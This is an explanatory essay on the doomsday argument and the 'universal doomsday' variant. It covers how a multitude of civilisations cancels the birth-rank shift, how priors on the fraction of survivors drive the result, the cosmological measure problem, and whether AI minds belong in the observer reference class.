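The classic argument omits the first step. It takes 0.9 as the chance that our civilisation is short-lived before the birth rank is known, then multiplies the odds by a million to get 0.9999999. This would be right if ours were the only civilisation, because every observer would be in it whether it was large or small. When there are many civilisations, the starting chance should be the fraction of observers who live in short-lived ones. The classic argument instead uses the fraction of civilisations that are short-lived, which is very different.

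None of this requires SIA, which extends similar reasoning to observers who might have existed but don't. In Olum's version of the numbered-rooms story, God tosses a coin and creates either ten people or a thousand. Olum, Leslie and Bostrom agree that if God creates both groups instead, a person in one of the first ten rooms is equally likely to be in either group.

The cancellation is simple for the copies of Earth in an infinite universe. Knobe and colleagues hold that the reference class must include every observer whose experience is indistinguishable from yours. Each planet whose history matches ours exactly up to today has one copy of you, so none of these planets deserves more weight than another. The chance that our civilisation ends early is therefore the fraction of them on which it does, which is the ordinary physical probability given the state of the world today. If AI destroys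 humanity on 10% of them, the risk from AI is 10%, and counting births doesn't change it.

We don't know that fraction, however, and our early position can still be evidence about how long civilisations last in general.

### Civilisations of every lifetime

The proof assumes two sizes of civilisation, but the same steps work for any mixture of lifetimes. Suppose every civilisation has the same constant population for as long as it lasts. Let g(T) be the distribution of total lifetimes T among civilisations, and m its mean.

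A civilisation that lasts twice as long contains twice as many observers. The probability density of finding yourself in a civilisation with lifetime T is therefore T × g(T)/m. Within it you are equally likely to live at any age t between 0 and T, which has density 1/T. Multiplying the two gives

p(T, t) = [T × g(T)/m] × (1/T) = g(T)/m, for T greater than t

The lifetime T cancels, as R did. Once you know the age t, the remaining factor 1/m is the same for every T, so the distribution of our civilisation's lifetime is g with all lifetimes shorter than t removed, and Gott's rule adds nothing to it. This is Caves's correction to Gott, except that g describes civilisations that really exist instead of someone's prior opinion.

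For example, suppose half of all civilisations last 1,000 years, 40% last 10,000 years and 10% last ten million years, and that ours is 5,000 years old. Our age rules out the first group. Of the remaining civilisations, four in five end at 10,000 years and one in five lasts ten million, so ours has a 20% chance of lasting beyond 10,000 years and the same chance of reaching ten million. Gott's rule would give a 50% chance of lasting beyond 10,000 years and a one in 2,000 chance of reaching ten million.

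The mean lifetime matters for a different question, which is how likely an observer was to find a civilisation at age t in the first place. Adding up g(T)/m over all lifetimes longer than t gives

p(t) = (fraction of civilisations that survive beyond t) ÷ m

In the example, the mean is about a million years. In a second, hypothetical universe, the longest-lived tenth last only 10,000 years, like the group below them. Half of all civilisations still survive beyond 5,000 years, but the mean falls to 5,500 years, so an observer there is about 183 times as likely to find their civilisation at the age of 5,000 years. Someone who doesn't know which universe is real should shift the odds by this factor towards the one with shorter lifetimes. That is why Knobe and colleagues say the argument applies only to effects that change the average lifetime.

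### How many civilisations it takes

Assuming an infinite universe is convenient but unnecessary. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, assume only a universe large enough to contain many civilisations, and the shift cancels in the same way. They don't say how many are enough, but we can work it out for a simple case.

Suppose there are n civilisations, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming long-lived, and R is again a million. If K of them become long-lived, a random observer has an early birth rank with probability n/(n − K + RK). Weighting each possible K by this probability gives the chance that our own civilisation will be long-lived.

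| Number of civilisations | Chance that ours becomes long-lived, given an early birth rank |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.0002% |
| 100 | 2.6% |
| 200 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% |

The classic doomsday argument applies in full if there is one civilisation, but has almost no force if there are a thousand. If no civilisation becomes long-lived, everyone has an early birth rank, whereas otherwise only about one observer in 100,000 does. An early rank is therefore strong evidence that every civilisation fails, but it makes that outcome likely only if its prior probability was not tiny. The prior probability is 35% with ten civilisations, but with 200 it is less than one in a billion, so universal failure remains very unlikely even given an early rank.

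If survival is rarer than 10%, more civilisations are needed to make sure that some survive. Their fates must also be at least partly independent. Gerig and colleagues show that if all civilisations are certain to share one fate, the classic result holds in full, because they then behave like a single civilisation.

A finite universe may contain aliens but no copies of us, and the cancellation then depends on whether the aliens belong in our reference class. Olum reports that Bostrom accepts the cancellation if there are many extraterrestrial civilisations of varying duration. Olum finds it very strange that our prospects should depend on beings too far away to ever affect us, and treats this as a reason to doubt SSA without SIA. Under SSA, distant civilisations change what we can infer from our birth rank, even though they don't change what will happen to us.

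### Simpson's forecast for humanity

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, also allows for many civilisations and treats the observer as a random draw from all their members, but he still obtains a forecast for our civilisation. He puts the risk of extinction at about 0.2% a year, with a 13% chance that humanity doesn't outlast this century. He says the result holds under either SSA or SIA, and that an infinite number of civilisations would have no clear effect on it.

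His model is a collection of urns that contain different numbers of balls, each numbered from 1 upwards. Someone tips all the balls into one enormous urn and draws a ball with the number r. The question is how many balls, N, were in the urn it came from. If the distribution of urn sizes p(N) is known and has mean μ, Simpson's general formula becomes

p(N|r) ∝ p(N)/μ, for N of at least r

and smaller urns are ruled out. Since μ is a fixed number, it makes no difference to the relative probabilities, and only the original distribution without its smallest urns remains. This is the cancellation again, with births in place of years. Ruling out the smallest civilisations can only increase the number of people we should expect ours to have.

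The forecast appears when Simpson treats the distribution as unknown. He assumes that the sizes of civilisations follow a Pareto distribution, a power law that also describes the populations of cities, with some minimum size. For that minimum he then adopts the same vague prior that Gott used for lifetimes. Each candidate distribution gets a weight of 1/μ, which favours those with smaller civilisations. Averaging over all of them gives

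p(N|r) = r/N², for N of at least r

which is Gott's rule applied to births. With 100 billion births so far and 140 million a year, it implies a risk of 0.14% a year. Simpson allows the number of past births to be up to three times higher or lower, which raises the average risk to nearly 0.2%.

The weight 1/μ is the same evidence about civilisations in general that Knobe and colleagues accept, so the specific figure must come from the prior. Simpson points out that his result doesn't depend on the Pareto index, which determines how quickly large civilisations become rarer. But it depends heavily on the prior for the minimum size. If all minimum sizes up to a million times the number of births so far are equally likely, and everything else stays the same, the risk falls to roughly 0.01% a year, and the chance that humanity ends before its total births double falls from 50% to about 5%. There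 is no good reason to prefer this flat prior, but we have no data on alien civilisations that could justify Simpson's either.

*How to Select Observers* (2020) disputes that a doomsday argument can work for all civilisations if it fails for ours alone. It shows that any shift in probability for our own world can be rewritten as a change in the weights of the possible distributions of worlds. Simpson's forecast fits this description well. The dispute with Knobe and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because they also say that we should apply to ourselves what we learn about civilisations in general. They deny only that our birth rank is evidence for a danger peculiar to us, such as an asteroid on a collision course with Earth.

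Lampton (2020), in *Doomsday*, rejects an earlier step in Simpson's reasoning. Simpson compares birth rank with latitude. He argues that the number of people born south of you is a reasonable estimate of the number born north of you, and asks why time should be any different. Lampton replies that we can know the whole distribution of people in space, but in time we have records only of the past. This objection is weaker in an infinite universe, which contains the complete histories of other civilisations. But nobody can observe those histories, so any estimate of f(S) must still come from ordinary evidence about what destroys civilisations.

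### The measure problem

The growing spheres work because all the civilisations lie in one connected space and share a natural starting time. Vilenkin defended this approach in *Unambiguous probabilities in an eternally inflating universe*, arguing that a single connected region is enough when all such regions are statistically alike. His *Eternal inflation and the present universe* acknowledges that this fails if some feature of physics is uniform within each island universe but differs between islands, because we can't learn from a single island how common each version is. *Anthropic prediction for Lambda and the Q catastrophe* adds that one can't extend the spheres across disconnected spaces. Comparing civilisations in different islands therefore requires some other rule for counting, which cosmologists call a measure, and the difficulty of choosing one is known as the measure problem.

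Many proposed measures use a cutoff in time. They count everything that happens before a certain moment, take the ratio, and then move that moment later and later. Unlike with the spheres, the answer depends on the choice of clock. An eternally inflating universe grows exponentially, so much of what is counted before any cutoff has only just formed.

The most obvious way to measure time, using clocks that move with the expansion of space, gives absurd results. Freivogel explains in *Making predictions in the multiverse* (2011) that it makes us e^(10^60) times more likely to live 13 billion years after our Big Bang than 13.7 billion. Cosmologists have rejected it because this conflicts with observation. Freivogel describes two main surviving proposals, one that measures time by how much space has expanded (scale factor time) and one based on the region of the future that an event can influence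 (light-cone time). According to *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025), nobody has fully solved the problem of choosing a measure, but most approaches lead to similar conclusions. According to *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026), however, different measures give widely varying predictions.

A cutoff makes observers who live later in a civilisation count for less, because more of them fall beyond it. Suppose those who live t years after their civilisation began have a weight of e^(−λt), where λ depends on the measure. The earlier calculation then becomes

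p(T, t) = g(T) × e^(−λt)/m_λ, for T greater than t

where m_λ is the mean lifetime with later years discounted in the same way. At a given age t, the new factor is the same for every T, so it drops out. The distribution of our civilisation's lifetime is still g without the lifetimes already exceeded. The cancellation therefore survives any measure that gives equal weight to two observers of the same age whose civilisations will have different futures.

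The choice of measure changes the mean, and with it the strength of the evidence about civilisations in general. Under the surviving measures, this change is small unless civilisations last for billions of years. Bousso and colleagues calculate that the weight of later observers declines over a timescale of about five billion years. A person who lives a million years from now counts about 0.02% less than one alive today, and a civilisation that lasts a billion years loses about 9% of its effective size. The effect would have been far greater under the rejected clock, because almost every observer counted would be early. An early birth rank would then be no surprise, and neither form of the doomsday argument would apply.

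Light-cone time might violate the condition of equal weight. Freivogel reports Vilenkin's objection that the time it assigns to an event depends partly on what happens afterwards, so in principle a civilisation's fate could alter the weight of its early members. This would matter only if a civilisation changed the expansion of space on a very large scale.

Cutoffs also create a paradox. Guth and Vanchurin try to resolve it in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011). Someone tosses a fair coin and sets your alarm for either a short sleep or a very long one. When you wake, the measure makes the short sleep more probable, because more of the long sleepers would wake after the cutoff. Bousso and colleagues conclude that time can end, and that some long sleepers never wake. They estimate a 50% chance that time will end for us within 3.7 billion years,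 which is about one in 50 million per century. Guth and Vanchurin argue that time goes on, but that outcomes which take longer to report are under-represented.

On either view, someone who surveyed the completed histories of civilisations would find too many short ones. This doesn't affect the cancellation, which compares people at the same birth rank before their civilisations' fates diverge. But if time can end, every civilisation faces one more small risk, unrelated to AI.

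Very late observers are also a problem for the spheres. If our region of space expands forever, random fluctuations will occasionally produce observers, known as Boltzmann brains, in otherwise empty space. Each sphere would then contain infinitely many of them but only a finite number of ordinary people, so a random observer would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain. Garriga and Vilenkin avoid this by assuming that observers exist only for a limited period after inflation ends. Freivogel notes that the leading time cutoffs similarly require every type of vacuum to decay before it produces too many Boltzmann brains.

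Olum came to doubt that any measure is adequate. In *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, Olum (2012) proposes two minimal axioms that any reasonable measure should satisfy, and proves that no measure satisfies both in a simple model. Some cases of eternal inflation do allow measures that satisfy both, but he finds these unacceptable for other reasons. If he is right, the 2006 proof lacks a secure definition of probability across an eternally inflating universe. This doesn't restore the classic argument, which also depends on a random draw of observers. In a finite universe with many civilisations, ordinary counting is enough, and the shift cancels without solving the measure problem.

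## How far the argument shifts the odds for all civilisations together

If the universe contains many civilisations, the chance that ours becomes long-lived equals the fraction of all civilisations that do, whatever our birth rank. Nobody knows this fraction, which Gerig and colleagues call f_L, but our early position in history is evidence about it. They use *datum D* for the fact that we live in a civilisation that has not yet grown large. Most observers would find D if almost every civilisation died young, but hardly anyone would if long-lived civilisations were common, because nearly everyone would then live late in one of them. So D is evidence that f_L is low, which reduces the estimated chance that any civilisation, including ours, becomes long-lived.

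Knobe and colleagues named this conclusion "universal doomsday" in 2006. It depends on assuming the self-sampling assumption (SSA) but not the self-indication assumption (SIA), and Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin disagree among themselves about whether to accept SIA.

### The 2006 formula and Gerig's correction

Knobe and colleagues update the frequency of short-lived civilisations directly with Bayes' rule:

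f_N(S) = P(N|S) f_prior(S) ÷ [P(N|S) f_prior(S) + P(N|L) f_prior(L)]

Here f_prior(S) is your best estimate, before you consider your birth rank N, of the fraction of civilisations that are short-lived, and f_N(S) is your estimate afterwards. P(N|S) and P(N|L) are the chances of having that birth rank in a short-lived and a long-lived civilisation, which as before are 1/N_S and 1/N_L. If a long-lived civilisation is a million times larger (R = 1,000,000) and you initially think half of all civilisations are short-lived, the formula raises your estimate to 99.9999%.

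Gerig objects that S and L change meaning partway through the argument. In f_prior(S), S means that a civilisation picked at random is short-lived, but in P(N|S) it means that our own civilisation is. The argument does not work if S keeps either meaning throughout. If S refers to our civilisation, the prior has to allow for the larger number of people in long-lived civilisations, which cancels the shift. If S refers to a civilisation picked at random, our birth rank is irrelevant to that civilisation's fate once we know the overall frequency of short-lived civilisations.

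Gerig fixes the problem by updating theories about how common short-lived civilisations are. Suppose that either all civilisations are short-lived or all are long-lived. Our birth rank is R times more probable on the first theory, so Bayes' rule multiplies its odds by R. This is the same answer as in 2006, but it now rests on an explicit assumption that every civilisation has the same fate, and under that assumption the classic argument keeps its full strength.

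Gerig then adds a third theory, that half of all civilisations die early. In his story of numbered rooms, if the three theories start out equally likely and you find yourself in room 7, you should be 99.997% sure that all civilisations are small. The theory that half of them are small gets 0.002%, and the theory that none are gets 0.001%. The middle theory is so unlikely because a universe with equal numbers of large and small civilisations still has nearly all its people in the large ones.

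Leslie and Olum treated the case of many worlds differently, letting a fair coin decide each civilisation's fate. Their participants conclude that the chance of doom is one half, and Gerig thinks they could hardly conclude anything else, since they know the coin is fair. Birth rank can only change the estimate of someone who is unsure how the coin is biased.

### Allowing every possible fraction

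A year later Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin worked out the update for all values of f_L between 0 and 1. Each civilisation, whether short-lived or long-lived, contains N_S people who find D. The average civilisation contains N_S(1 − f_L) + N_L f_L people in all. The chance that a random observer finds D is the first number divided by the second:

P(D|f_L) = N_S ÷ [N_S(1 − f_L) + N_L f_L] = 1 ÷ [1 + f_L(R − 1)]

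For R = 1,000,000 this gives the following chances.

| Fraction of civilisations that become long-lived | Chance that an observer finds D |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One in a million | 50% |
| One in a thousand | 0.1% |
| Half | 0.0002% |
| All | 0.0001% |

The evidence barely distinguishes a universe where half of all civilisations survive from one where all do. But it raises the odds of a universe with no survivors, relative to one where a thousandth survive, by a factor of about a thousand. Your conclusion therefore depends mostly on how much probability you gave beforehand to very small values of f_L, the fraction of civilisations that survive.

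The simplest prior treats every value of f_L as equally likely, so that your chance of survival before considering D is 50%. Weighting each value by the chance of D and then averaging gives

P(L|D) = 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1)

where P(L|D) is the chance that our civilisation becomes long-lived and ln is the natural logarithm. For R = 1,000,000 the answer is about 7%. The old argument, starting from the same 50%, gives about one in a million.

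The 7% reflects a wide range of opinion about f_L. There is a 5% chance that more than half of all civilisations survive, and a 50% chance that fewer than one in a thousand do.

R could be much larger than a million. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum supposes that 1% of a galaxy's 100 billion stars have planets worth settling, and that each planet supports as many people as Earth. A civilisation that filled its galaxy would then be a billion times larger than ours. Spreading to other galaxies could multiply its numbers by another ten million, and collecting most of each star's energy by another billion, for a total factor of 10^25. Because the formula contains only the logarithm of R, the survival chance falls slowly as R grows, from 4.8% if R is a billion to 1.7% if R is 10^25.

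This mild result leaves our own position very surprising. Under the uniform prior with R at a million, the chance of finding D was only 14 in a million before the update. At least half of all observers would find D only if no more than about one civilisation in a million survived, and even updating the uniform prior on D gives that just a 5% chance. Olum regards a mismatch this large as a sign that something is wrong, either with our picture of how civilisations develop or with this way of reasoning about observers.

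### More than one threat

Civilisations face several dangers, and one that survives nuclear war may still die of something else. Gerig and colleagues therefore consider N independent threats and use the uniform prior for the fraction of civilisations that survives each. The fraction that survives all of them is the product f_1 × f_2 × ... × f_N. Before considering D, the chance of survival is 1/2^N. Afterwards, if ln R is much larger than N, it is approximately

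P(L|D) ≈ N!/(ln R)^N

where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. The table uses their exact formula with R = 1,000,000.

| Independent threats | Survival chance before D | After D | Old argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% | 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 25% | 1% | 1 in 3 million |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% | 1 in 7 million |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.02% | 1 in 31 million |

With five threats, D reduces the chance of survival by a factor of about 150. This is a large change, but the old argument reduces it by a factor of nearly a million.

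The number of threats is itself uncertain. Gerig and colleagues point out that before the 1930s nobody could have imagined nuclear war. To model this, they suppose that each threat destroys half of the civilisations that face it and put a prior on the number of threats instead. In one version the prior falls off like one side of a bell curve, in proportion to e^(−(N/N0)²), where N0 sets the width. When R is large enough, the survival chance after D is approximately

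P(L|D) ≈ ½ e^(−0.12 N0²)

With N0 = 5, the expected number of threats is about three, and the chance of survival falls from 37% to about 2.5%, which the paper rounds to 2%. With N0 = 10, the expected number is between five and six, and the chance of survival falls from 21% to about three in a million by the paper's formula, although the paper prints two in a million. The three-in-a-million figure applies only if R is above roughly 20 billion.

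This small change in the prior matters so much because each additional threat halves the number of long-lived civilisations and so makes D almost twice as probable. That increase outweighs the bell curve's decline until the number of threats reaches about 0.35 × N0², which is about nine when N0 is 5. When N0 is 10, someone who expected about six threats ends up believing in about 35, each of which kills half of the civilisations that reach it.

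The bell curve falls very steeply in the end. Gerig and colleagues also try an exponential prior, in which each additional threat is a fixed fraction s as likely as the one before. They set s to 3/4, so the expected number of threats is three. If q is the fraction of civilisations that survives each threat, here one half, the chance of survival before D is

P(L) = (1 − s)/(1 − sq) = 0.25/0.625 = 0.4

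The paper reports this chance as 0.8, but its formula gives 0.4. After D, with R at a billion, the chance of survival is about four in a million.

The bell curve with N0 = 5 gives almost the same initial odds as the exponential prior, with about three expected threats and a 37% chance of survival. The doomsday argument lowers that chance to 2.5%, which is still several thousand times higher than under the exponential prior. The two priors differ mainly in how much credence they give to universes with very many threats, which almost nobody would think about. The chance of 30 or more threats is about one in 5,600 under the exponential prior and less than one in 10^16 under the bell curve. No study of asteroids, pandemics or computers could tell us which prior better describes our ignorance.

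An exponential prior can also give a hopeful answer. If s is 0.4, the prior probability falls faster with each additional threat than the chance of survival does. D then lowers the chance of survival from 75% to 33%, and making R larger has almost no further effect.

### Very deadly theories and the harmonic mean

These results have a common explanation. When every value of f_L that you take seriously is well above 1/R, the chance of finding D is almost exactly proportional to 1/f_L. Weighting by 1/f_L and averaging gives

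P(L|D) ≈ 1 ÷ (average of 1/f_L under the prior)

which is the *harmonic mean* of the values of f_L. Before considering D, the chance of survival was their ordinary mean. Small values pull a harmonic mean down much further. For example, a car that covers half of its route at 100 km/h and the other half at 1 km/h averages less than 2 km/h, because it spends almost all of its time on the slow half.

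Suppose you are 99% sure that half of all civilisations survive, but think there is a 1% chance that only one in 10,000 does. Your chance of survival starts at 49.5%. The average of 1/f_L is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 102, so after D your chance of survival is just under 1%, and you are 98% sure that only one in 10,000 civilisations survives. In a more extreme example from Gerig and colleagues, if you think there is one chance in a million that only a billionth of all civilisations grow large, and R is much greater than a billion, your chance of survival is at most about one in a thousand.

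Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, apply the doomsday shift to the total number of humans. It weights each possible total N by 1/N, a factor they call "relatively modest" because a strong prior can outweigh it. They imagine a woman who learns that she is the last human alive. The same reasoning, run backwards, implies that few people lived before her, but she would have so much information about the past that the argument would hardly change her mind.

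They are right that good evidence can overcome a factor of 1/N, but we have no comparable records of other civilisations. The harmonic mean shows how strong a prior about them would need to be. Even if you are confident that f_L is probably around one half, your chance of survival stays above 10% when R is much greater than a billion only if you give less than one chance in 100 million to the theory that just a billionth of civilisations survive.

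Even someone who finds that theory implausible would struggle to justify so much confidence. Olum finds it hard to imagine that all but one in a billion civilisations die young, but he describes a way it could happen, in which nine obstacles each stop 90% of the civilisations that reach them. His examples include nuclear war, nanotechnology, the loss of separate individuals and a decision not to colonise the galaxy. He considers the idea a stretch but perhaps the best explanation available. Someone who gives it a 1% chance, and accepts SSA without SIA, must put the chance of becoming long-lived at no more than about one in five million, even if R is only a billion.

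The uniform prior avoids such results because it gives very little weight to small fractions. Under it, the chance that fewer than one civilisation in a million survives is one in a million. Gerig and colleagues call this prior reasonable for someone without much quantitative information, but Gott's vague prior, which gives equal credence to each factor of ten, represents ignorance just as well. If f_L lies between one in a million and one, the chance of survival under Gott's prior is 7% before taking D into account. If R is a billion, the chance after taking D into account is about 14 in a million, compared with 4.8% under the uniform prior.

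Research on the origin of life has had the same difficulty. Brewer and colleagues describe an early analysis that found strong evidence that life begins easily, because it began so soon after the Earth formed. Much of that evidence came from the prior, which the analysts had not meant to be informative. When Brewer spread the prior evenly over many orders of magnitude, the evidence became weak and low rates remained plausible. The uniform prior for f_L might similarly make universal doomsday look milder, although nobody has data to show that the vague prior is better.

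### The limit of a factor of R

The harmonic mean formula fails when f_L is close to zero, because 1/f_L grows without limit and the chance of finding D does not. That chance ranges from 1/R, if all civilisations become long-lived, to 1, if none do, so finding D can't increase the probability of any theory by more than a factor of R.

This limit stops the argument from making extremely improbable theories likely, even if they are extremely deadly. Suppose R is a million and someone assigns a probability of one in a trillion to a law of nature that destroys every civilisation. After taking D into account, the probability of that law is still no more than one in a million. Gerig and colleagues conclude that scenarios with prior probabilities below 1/R never matter much.

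The limit also explains why their exponential prior does not make doom certain. Each additional threat nearly doubles the probability of D only while long-lived civilisations still contain most of the people. With R at a billion, the doubling stops at about 30 threats, when only one civilisation in a billion survives. D is hardly more probable in a universe with 50 threats than in one with 35, and the universe with 50 had a lower prior probability.

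But the protection is weak when R is large. Under the exponential prior, increasing R from a billion to Olum's 10^25 lowers the chance of survival from four in a million to about two in 10^15. Under the uniform prior, the same increase lowers it only from 4.8% to 1.7%. So the need for a good estimate of R also depends on the prior.

### Civilisations that stay small without dying young

So far every civilisation has had one of two sizes. In an appendix, Gerig and colleagues allow any mixture of sizes, provided that every civilisation gets at least as far as ours has. If n_0 is the number of people in our civilisation so far, the chance that a random observer is among the first n_0 people in their own civilisation is

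P(D|mixture) = n_0 ÷ (mean number of observers per civilisation)

The mean size of the civilisations is the only feature of the mixture that affects the chance of D. A small fraction of gigantic civilisations lowers that chance as much as a larger fraction of moderately big ones, if the mean is the same.

Simpson includes civilisations that never reach our birth rank, so the weight of each mixture is the fraction that do reach it, divided by the mean civilisation size. He illustrates this with 20 numbered balls in ten of his urns. The mean is always two balls per urn, but one arrangement contains five times as many balls numbered 3 as another, so drawing a 3 favours the first arrangement by five to one. In the same way, our birth rank gives less support to a universe in which many civilisations die before their 100 billionth birth, because those civilisations contain nobody in our position.

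The formula for the mean depends on the number of observers, not on when or why civilisations end. Suppose that in one universe every civilisation ends in catastrophe after 200 billion births. At the present birth rate, we would reach that number in less than 800 years. In another universe, every civilisation settles at a stable population of ten million, with 125,000 births a year, and lasts another 800,000 years before reaching 200 billion. Our birth rank is equally probable in both, so it doesn't help us work out which universe is real. The calculation treats the civilisations in both universes identically, although "short-lived" is a misleading name for those in the second.

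Populations could shrink in this way without any disaster. Spears and Geruso (2023) show in *With a Whimper* that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would make the population fall faster and further than most people realise. Chappell (2025) estimates that 120 billion people have been born so far, and calculates that on such a path fewer than 150 billion would ever be born. If intelligent species everywhere start having small families once they become rich, nearly all observers will find themselves in small civilisations, as we do. D favours this theory by about four to three over one in which every civilisation is destroyed after 200 billion births.

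This possibility offers only limited comfort. Spears and Geruso warn that a small population could succumb to threats that a larger one would survive, so decline may make extinction more likely. But the possibility does change what the argument is evidence for. Gerig and colleagues describe their short-lived civilisations as victims of existential threats, but D raises the probability of anything that keeps civilisations small, including a preference for staying at home. As Olum says of the universal argument, it implies that almost no civilisation lasts long but does not identify the cause.

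### A shift whose size depends on the prior

Universal doomsday can only lower the chance that our civilisation becomes long-lived, or leave it unchanged. The formula of Gerig and colleagues also implies that, for any given prior chance of survival, universal doomsday lowers that chance no further than the classic doomsday argument does. The next table shows four people who all start by giving our civilisation a 50% chance of survival, with R set to a million.

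| Opinion about f_L before D | Survival chance after D |
|---|---|
| Exactly half of all civilisations survive | 50% |
| Any fraction from 40% to 60% is equally likely | 49% |
| Any fraction from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 7% |
| Either all survive or none do, with equal chances | 0.0001% |

The person in the first row is certain of f_L, so D does not change their estimate of it. The person in the last row is certain that all civilisations share the same fate and gets the classic result. The results for the other two fall in between and depend on how much credence each gives to very low survival rates.

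This is a shift in the sense used earlier. It doesn't set a minimum risk of staying small that everyone must accept, because the person in the first row can consistently keep the risk at 50%, and someone sure that 90% of civilisations survive could keep it at 10%. It doesn't set a maximum either, since the risk after D can be very close to 100%. Gerig and colleagues conclude that the fraction of civilisations that grow large is unlikely to exceed a few percent, but this holds only for priors like most of those they tried.

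The shift also concerns an average over civilisations, and we may have reasons to think ours is better or worse placed than most. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Vilenkin suggested that civilisations could improve their odds by starting to colonise space early and not stopping. If he is right, a civilisation's choices affect its chances even after we account for the shift, and estimating how much requires evidence about particular threats and ways of avoiding them.

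## Which beings count as observers, and whether AI minds do

Universal doomsday treats every member of a galaxy-wide civilisation as someone we might have been. This assumption is natural if those members are people on other planets, but less so if they are machines. If only humans belong to the reference class, a galaxy full of machine minds adds nothing to R, and the civilisation that built them counts as one that stayed small.

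Deciding which beings to count as observers is called the reference-class problem. Cosmologists face it too when they test theories of many universes by asking what a typical observer would see. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) describes it as "a principled ambiguity" in that method. Of the three classes that matter most here, the narrowest contains only observers whose experience you couldn't tell apart from your own. A wider one contains all humans, including any on distant copies of Earth, and the widest contains all thinking beings, including aliens and perhaps machines.

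### What depends on the class

Under SSA, a theory of the universe gives your observations this probability:

P(your observations, given the theory) = (observers indistinguishable from you) ÷ (all members of the class)

In an infinite universe, both numbers are counts within a growing sphere.

The cancellation for our own civilisation doesn't depend on how many observers the reference class contains. Suppose you know what fraction of civilisations survive and want to know whether yours will. If the class has M members, you have the same chance, 1/M, of being any one of the observers indistinguishable from you. Your chance of living in a short-lived civilisation is therefore the share of those observers who live in one, which doesn't depend on M. The result is the same whether or not the class also contains machines or aliens, so Knobe and colleagues need only the weak premise that it includes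 every observer indistinguishable from you.

Restoring the classic argument would require a class that includes the later members of our own civilisation but leaves out our duplicates elsewhere. Bostrom's FAQ on the doomsday argument discusses a similar mistake, in which a gifted one-year-old applies the argument to her own life and concludes that she will almost certainly die before she is 40. Bostrom considers her class far too narrow because it contains only moments of her own life. Once it includes moments from other people's lives, her age no longer supports her conclusion, because long and short lives each contain one first year.

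Learning about civilisations in general is different, because it involves comparing theories that imply different numbers of observers. In the narrowest reference class, every member observes datum D. D therefore has a probability of 1 however many civilisations survive, so observing it is no evidence about how many do.

With a wider class, the likelihood formula of Gerig and colleagues still applies, but R counts only members of the class. Under their uniform prior, the chance of survival stays at 50% if R is 1 and falls to 32% if R is 10, 14% if R is 1,000 and 7% if R is a million. The universal argument therefore works only if the class includes later observers, and it is stronger the more of them there are.

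Another way to avoid the update is to treat ourselves as a random civilisation instead of random individuals. A civilisation that fills its galaxy then counts only once, however many people live in it. Olum objects that dwarf galaxies outnumber large ones, yet nobody is surprised to live in a large galaxy, because that is where most stars are. He also imagines an experimenter who divides thousands of people into equal numbers of groups of 10 and groups of 1,000. Anyone invited to take part should be 99% sure of joining a group of 1,000. Brewer and colleagues also prefer to count individuals, since each person has their own memories and circumstances to reason from.

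### Reasons for and against the narrowest class

In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom calls the narrowest reference class neat, clear-cut and non-arbitrary. Tomasik objects in *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that reference classes are arbitrary and don't correspond to anything physically real. He suggests that in an infinite universe, treating indistinguishable observers as equally likely may be enough to reach some conclusions.

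Bostrom nevertheless rejects the narrowest class because using it means ignoring good evidence. He imagines three people in separate rooms, each able to see only their own beard. Under one theory, two of the beards are black and one is white, and under a rival theory the numbers are reversed. If you see that your beard is black, this seems to favour the first theory by two to one. But if the class contains only people with black beards, everyone in it sees a black beard under either theory, so you have to stay at even odds.

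Cosmology has the same problem. The faint radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a big enough universe, some observers would mistakenly measure 2.7 degrees even if the true temperature were 3.1. If the reference class contains only observers who measure what we do, our measurement can't favour the theory that most observers find 2.7 over the theory that hardly any do. Theories of an infinite universe generally predict that someone has our data, so with such a narrow class we could hardly ever use data to choose between them.

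But a slightly wider class is enough to avoid this. In a later chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom shows that the class only has to include observers whose experience differs a little from ours, for example in the temperature they measure. It doesn't have to include people born a thousand years from now, let alone machines. Ordinary science therefore gives us a good reason to reject the narrowest class, but it doesn't require a class wide enough for universal doomsday.

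### Reasons for and against the widest class

A reference class of all thinking beings avoids having to decide which are similar enough to us, but it also causes the most problems. In *The Doomsday Argument*, an earlier chapter, Bostrom says that SSA leads to the doomsday argument "given that we use the universal reference class". He finds some of the other consequences hard to believe. In one thought experiment, Adam and Eve know that they will have billions of descendants if Eve becomes pregnant. If those descendants belong to the class, Adam and Eve would be extraordinarily early members of it. Under SSA, they should therefore be almost certain that sex won't lead to a pregnancy, whatever they know about biology.

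Bostrom uses a simpler case to show how a narrower class avoids such results. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one person, who has a black beard. On heads it creates two, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on.

Bostrom counts *observer-moments*, which are brief stretches of an observer's experience, and here he counts one for each person in each hour. If the coin lands tails, there are two moments, and in one of them a person knows that their beard is black. If it lands heads, there are four, and a person knows this in only one. If all the moments belong to the same class, the probability of finding that one's beard is black is 1/2 on tails and 1/4 on heads, so someone who finds this should lower their probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3. This is a small doomsday argument, in which the black-bearded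 person corresponds to an early human and the white-bearded one to a later human.

If people who know they have a black beard instead form a class of their own, every member sees a black beard whichever way the coin landed, so the chance of heads stays at 1/2. Bostrom thinks this division is reasonable because people in the light know something relevant that people in the dark don't. He doesn't claim to have ruled out the widest class, and anyone who can accept its consequences may keep it. He suspects the choice of class will always be partly subjective, like the choice of a prior.

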